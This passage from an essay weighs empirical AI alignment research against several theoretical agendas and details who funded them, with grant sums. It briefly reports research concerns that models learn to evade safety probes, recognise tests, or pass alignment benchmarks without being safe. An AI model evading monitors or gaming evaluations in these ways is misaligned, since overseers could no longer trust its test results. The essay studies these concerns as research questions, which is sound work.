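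Others adopted what the survey calls *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which uses simple tools on particular safety problems instead of trying to explain a whole model. Linear probes fit this approach well, but *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, a report by the safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions probes that a model learns to evade.

### What good measurements have not bought

Empirical researchers have thus been better at finding their own errors. Finding errors does not by itself make AI safe, as an outside review of Anthropic's safety case in 2026 shows.

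Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight steps that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Two of the steps are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment had gone unnoticed, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

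METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training that had made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check much of the evidence themselves.

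A calculation with invented numbers shows why the reason matters. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and gets past its safeguards is between 1% and 30%, and nobody can narrow it down. If such a model would have only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is between 0.001% and 0.03%, which is low either way. If better abilities raise that 0.1% to 50%, the overall risk rises to between 0.5% and 15%, even though the first assessment contained no mistake.

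Researchers measure capabilities best, but even that evidence leaves room for disagreement. METR's evaluators had extensive private data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

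Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark means that a model is safe or that it learned to pass the benchmark in training. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

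A defender of the four theories could fairly say that empirical researchers have the same difficulty with "aligned" that Critch has with "boundary violation". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. If the hard part is still ahead, researchers may have learned little about it from years of progress on current models.

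Empirical evidence has changed AI developers' decisions. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. There is no similar example for any of the four theories.

### Whether empirical methods reach the theories' problems

Empirical researchers can answer some of the theorists' questions with their own methods. If they could answer all of them, a funder would have little reason to pay for the theories.

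For each agenda in the survey, Arb Research marked which of Dalrymple's core safety problems it could ideally solve. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the survey's website, lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values but only six for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. All six are theoretical or concern several agents, and one of them covers alternatives to agent-level alignment. Because the marks reflect what an agenda might achieve if it succeeded, they do not show that the theorists are making progress, but they do suggest that the largest empirical agendas are not aimed at corrigibility.

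Experimenters can measure how often an AI persuades people, but the results do not show which kinds of persuasion violate someone's boundary.

The results from sparse autoencoders are a warning for hierarchical agency, because researchers would have to find subagents inside a model. When they used sparse autoencoders to look for individual concepts, which are simpler, they did not find a single natural way to divide up the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, another paper that Arb Research lists, reports this result. Subagents may be easier to find than concepts, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

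Live theory's warning that safety tools may stop working on new substrates can already be partly tested. Researchers can train a probe on one system and try it on another. DeepMind's probes worked on new jailbreaks, but only within one model. Another paper in the survey reports transferring safety interventions between language models, though these are still similar. Repeating the test on increasingly different systems would show how far the tools carry over. Even if they all failed, live theory would be only one possible response, as the group accepts in *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities*.

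Structural risk is the furthest from what empirical alignment researchers usually measure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's report, lists the three dangers the report covers: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It notes that the list is not exhaustive. A company could pass a strict review on all three while its customers replaced their staff with its models and governments came to depend less on taxpayers. Testing the models more thoroughly would not reveal this, but comparing countries over time might. The survey would probably exclude such comparisons because they concern indirect risk.

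## Who has paid for the work

A few private donors seem to have funded most of the work on boundaries, hierarchical agency and live theory, while empirical alignment researchers can often draw on an AI company's budget. The largest known donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

The table lists five grants. The two largest appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The table leaves out the funding Kulveit's group received before 2025, some of which also came from SFF.

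| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | Kulveit's group | $706,000, including a $306,000 matching pledge | 2025 | General support |
| SFF | Live Theory | $128,000, including a $70,000 matching pledge | 2025 | General support |
| Scott Alexander (ACX Grants) | Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono | $40,000 | 2024 | Research following the first boundaries workshop |
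| Richard Ngo, through the website Manifund | Groundless | $15,000 | 2025 | A residency of three to four weeks |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Chris Lakin | $5,000 | 2023 | The first boundaries workshop |

Together the five grants come to $894,000, but $376,000 of that depends on other donors giving too.

### Kulveit's group and live theory

Kulveit's group belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study, a small interdisciplinary institute at Charles University. A nonprofit also supports the group, which allows it to pay competitive salaries. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* described the group as "fully funded" when it started in 2022. SFF's 2025 grant and the grant for live theory both go to Epistea, a nonprofit that Kulveit co-founded.

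SFF asks several recommenders to say how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to rely on each recommender, and software combines the numbers, so an applicant doesn't need broad support. Three recommenders on SFF's Freedom Track accounted for $689,000 of the money for Kulveit's group, while the six on the Main Track accounted for only $17,000. SFF also simulated a recommender that averaged everyone's valuations, and it gave nothing to Kulveit's group or to live theory. This result may partly reflect how much the two were already due to receive.

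A matching pledge pays out only if other people give. SFF offers different rates, such as one or three dollars for each dollar from outside. To collect the whole pledge, Kulveit's group would have to raise $306,000 elsewhere at the first rate or $102,000 at the second. SFF gave a higher evaluation to applicants who accepted money in this form, so the total may be more than it would have given outright.

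Even without the pledge, the group was due $400,000. On the same basis, METR and FAR.AI, which both do a lot of empirical work, were due $120,000 and $200,000. Tallinn's fund clearly did not neglect theory, but the comparison does not show that theory is better funded overall, because METR has other large backers.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also estimated that, with another $15 million, its recommenders would have given $190,000 to one project hosted by Epistea and $1.21 million to METR (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). No other Epistea project is listed, so Kulveit's group, live theory, or possibly both would have gained little or nothing.

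### What the boundaries grant bought

The Foresight Institute, the donor Blake Borgeson and the Long-Term Future Fund had already paid for the first boundaries workshop when Alexander made his $40,000 grant. The money was to "fund further promising research", according to the grant announcement quoted in Scene Wiki's *Chris Lakin*. Lakin (2023) had planned to bring together "chefs", such as Dalrymple and Critch, who had thought a lot about boundaries, and "cooks", who had time to carry out the projects. Lakin promised to return the money if the workshop produced no interesting projects.

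Lakin spent most of the grant on the second workshop instead, and used the rest for three small grants: $4,100 for a project by Tushant Jha, $3,000 for Manuel Baltieri to travel from Japan to a conference, and $3,000 for Thomas Cederborg to work on definitions of autonomy and boundaries. These total $10,100, so if Lakin spent the whole grant, about $30,000 went to the five-day workshop. It is reasonable to change a plan when mathematicians say the concepts aren't ready, but the grant paid for very little of the research it was meant to support.

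### How to count ARIA's money

Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, far more than all the grants in the table combined. That money should not count as funding for boundaries, because the programme's founding document did not use Critch's concept.

ARIA's largest planned award was £18 million for one nonprofit to develop the machine learning behind the programme. In the first phase, ARIA was to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It cancelled the award when it changed direction, and it is unclear whether the £18 million went to the programme's later work on proof tools and cybersecurity.

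One of ARIA's smaller funding calls was closer to the topic of structural risk. ARIA invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how society could govern AI systems of this kind through representative institutions, which would have suited researchers interested in institutions better than those interested in Markov blankets.

### Funders without published sums

Arb Research lists the Future of Life Institute and Emmett Shear as funders of alternatives to agent-level alignment. It lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and Macroscopic Ventures as funders of the theory of aligning multiple AIs. It does not say how much each gave, and some of the money probably went to research that has little to do with the four theories.

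Groundless thanks the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF, GoodForever and Manifund as previous funders, again without saying how much each gave. Its collaborators on *Live Governance* reported that they had received no funding in the previous twelve months and had an application pending with the Future of Life Institute.

Funding for structural risk research is the hardest to estimate because universities or AI companies pay many of the researchers' salaries. Anthropic's staff could study 1.5 million conversations with Claude partly because they worked for the company that held them, and a $40,000 grant would not have bought that access.

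### What the large calls would accept

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. The average of $1.9 million per area is more than twice the total of the five grants in the table. Because the call was for technical research, it would probably have excluded a study of whether governments neglect citizens whose taxes they no longer need. An experiment in which two AI sellers adapt to each other would have had a better chance of funding, even though it tests part of the same theory.

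The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has published the kinds of question it wants researchers to answer. *Learning Theory*, one topic on the project's agenda, includes the questions of how quickly models forget safety constraints when developers keep fine-tuning them, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on that rate. Most of its questions call for a prediction, a measurable quantity or a proof. It also calls for guarantees about agents that can run on the largest current hardware, rather than idealised agents that nobody could build.

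UK AISI asks whether training can create internal processes with different objectives, and whether researchers could reconstruct those objectives from a model's saved states and training data. Hierarchical agency fits this topic best, because the work is close to looking for subagents inside a network. The proposed test of whether bringing out a hostile persona makes it easier to suppress would also fit. A proposal to find the mathematics of kindness would not, because the applicants could not say what would count as an answer.

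Live theory's argument about substrates also partly fits the topic. One of the topic's questions is how networks stay accurate when developers train them to store their weights in very few bits. An applicant could ask whether safety training survives the same change. Theory-prompts would be harder to fund this way, since the topic calls for quantities that different researchers can measure.

Boundaries has no obvious place in a topic about how networks learn. Its best chance of funding may be ARIA's current cybersecurity call, which pays teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its security while another team attacks it. Someone could propose to prove that an AI's sandbox passes information only through listed channels. This would apply Critch's advice on boxing an AI, but it would leave out persuasion and consent.

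Work on structural risk would qualify for either of the two large funding calls only if the rules were read generously. Researchers can test parts of it with experiments on AI models, as El and Zou did. But if they can get money only for those parts, they will keep learning about models and leave the claims about institutions untested.

### Whether small grants explain the results

A defender of these theories could argue that low funding perpetuates itself. A few thousand dollars pays for a workshop or an essay, and the next funder, seeing only workshops and essays, offers another few thousand.

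Two of the budgets support this argument, because neither could reasonably be expected to produce a controlled experiment. *Live Governance* included a $3,000 version of its project, which would have explored possible tools without building any or turning them into policy proposals. Prasad asked for $30,000 to cover accommodation, food, travel, visas, a cook and logistics staff for the live theory residency, and raised half of it, all from Ngo.

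But small grants were normal in AI safety at the time, and other people did more with them. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the Long-Term Future Fund made 141 grants in eleven months. They were worth $5.36 million in total, an average of about $38,000, almost the size of the boundaries grant. Joshua Clymer rented computing power for just $1,500 and tested whether the reward models used in training learn to judge if an answer follows instructions. They did not, and gave higher scores to answers that resembled text from the internet.

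Another grant, for $40,000, paid for outside writers to help Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid turn their work on steering language models into academic papers, and two preprints followed. The comparison with boundaries is not entirely fair, because Thiergart and MacDiarmid had already done most of the research. Still, the example shows that a grant of this size can bring an idea to new readers in a form they can check.

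How long funding lasts may matter more than the size of each payment. The Long-Term Future Fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, or $160,000 in all. The grant Zhang and colleagues describe was for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but Smith and several collaborators also published early results on sparse autoencoders. Zhang considered these results and Anthropic's similar ones among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher disagreed strongly, arguing that only Anthropic's version gave others enough evidence to build on. Smith's results followed steady funding, but Anthropic, which had much more money, may have produced better ones at about the same time.

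None of the five grants in the table funds a named person to work on boundaries for six months or more. Lakin expected the second workshop to cost about $75,000. At the rate the Long-Term Future Fund paid Smith, the same amount would have paid one researcher for eleven months, which might have been long enough to try Critch's definition on a small simulated world.

Kulveit's group is a better test because it has had staff and regular funding since 2022. It has produced an influential argument about gradual disempowerment and experiments on how models choose between texts, but not the formalism it was founded to look for. Lack of money does not explain this well. However, the group also spent much of its time on other work, and because the funding was general support, it is unclear how much went to the theory. *Gradual Disempowerment* and the first version of the experiments both came before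 the 2025 grant, so the grant cannot explain them, though SFF may have been rewarding past output.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, is also small, with only about three full-time researchers, but has fared differently. Arb Research lists SFF, ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving among its funders. The agenda has produced, among other things, proofs about how well an agent can do when it is uncertain about its environment. Institutional funding may have made those proofs possible, or the prospect of proofs may have helped attract the funding. Either way, the agenda got funded despite being abstract. Sam Eisenstat, whose grasshopper argument challenged Critch's approach, also received $593,000 from SFF in 2025 for a separate research programme.

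The circularity argument is therefore fairly convincing for boundaries and live theory, where nobody seems to have paid for the obvious tests, but much weaker for hierarchical agency. A funder who wants to break the circle could pay for one of those tests, such as comparing a theory-prompt with a checklist, instead of another gathering. There is some precedent for favouring work that others ignore, since the Long-Term Future Fund became stricter about mechanistic interpretability in 2024 because other funders had started to support it.

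### A small circle of donors

Grants can also look like independent endorsements when they are not. Ngo paid for the live theory residency and works on a related theory of agents made of agents. Shear funds alternatives to agent-level alignment and also contributes to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Alexander, who made the boundaries grant, as a recommender for the fund that year. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* names Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, among the contributors to Kulveit's group.

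None of this is improper, because in a field this small, the people who understand an idea well enough to fund it are often working on something similar. But three grants from people who talk to each other may not reflect three independent opinions.

Some funders deliberately rely on individual enthusiasm. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Long-Term Future Fund leans towards making a grant when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral, because it hopes to find a few projects with very large effects. This is a sensible way to find unusual ideas, and a committee that required agreement might give nothing to theories as unfinished as these. It also makes a grant weak evidence that most experts think an idea will work.

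### Funding in late 2026

Money for AI safety had been growing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million over two rounds in 2022, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and expected to distribute $34.9 million in its single 2025 round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that AI received 86% of the 2025 money and describes a shift away from the fund's earlier, more varied giving.

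For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $10–20 million for its Main Track and $2–4 million for its Freedom Track. It expected to announce its recommendations in September, so the 2025 figures for Kulveit's group and live theory may already be out of date. The planned amounts are a poor guide to what either will get. In 2025 the Freedom Track's estimate was also $2–4 million, but its recommenders allocated nearly $14 million. The $689,000 they gave Kulveit's group was 5% of that total, but would have been 17–34% of the planned budget. The group's largest known grant therefore depended on Tallinn's willingness to spend several times what the fund had planned.
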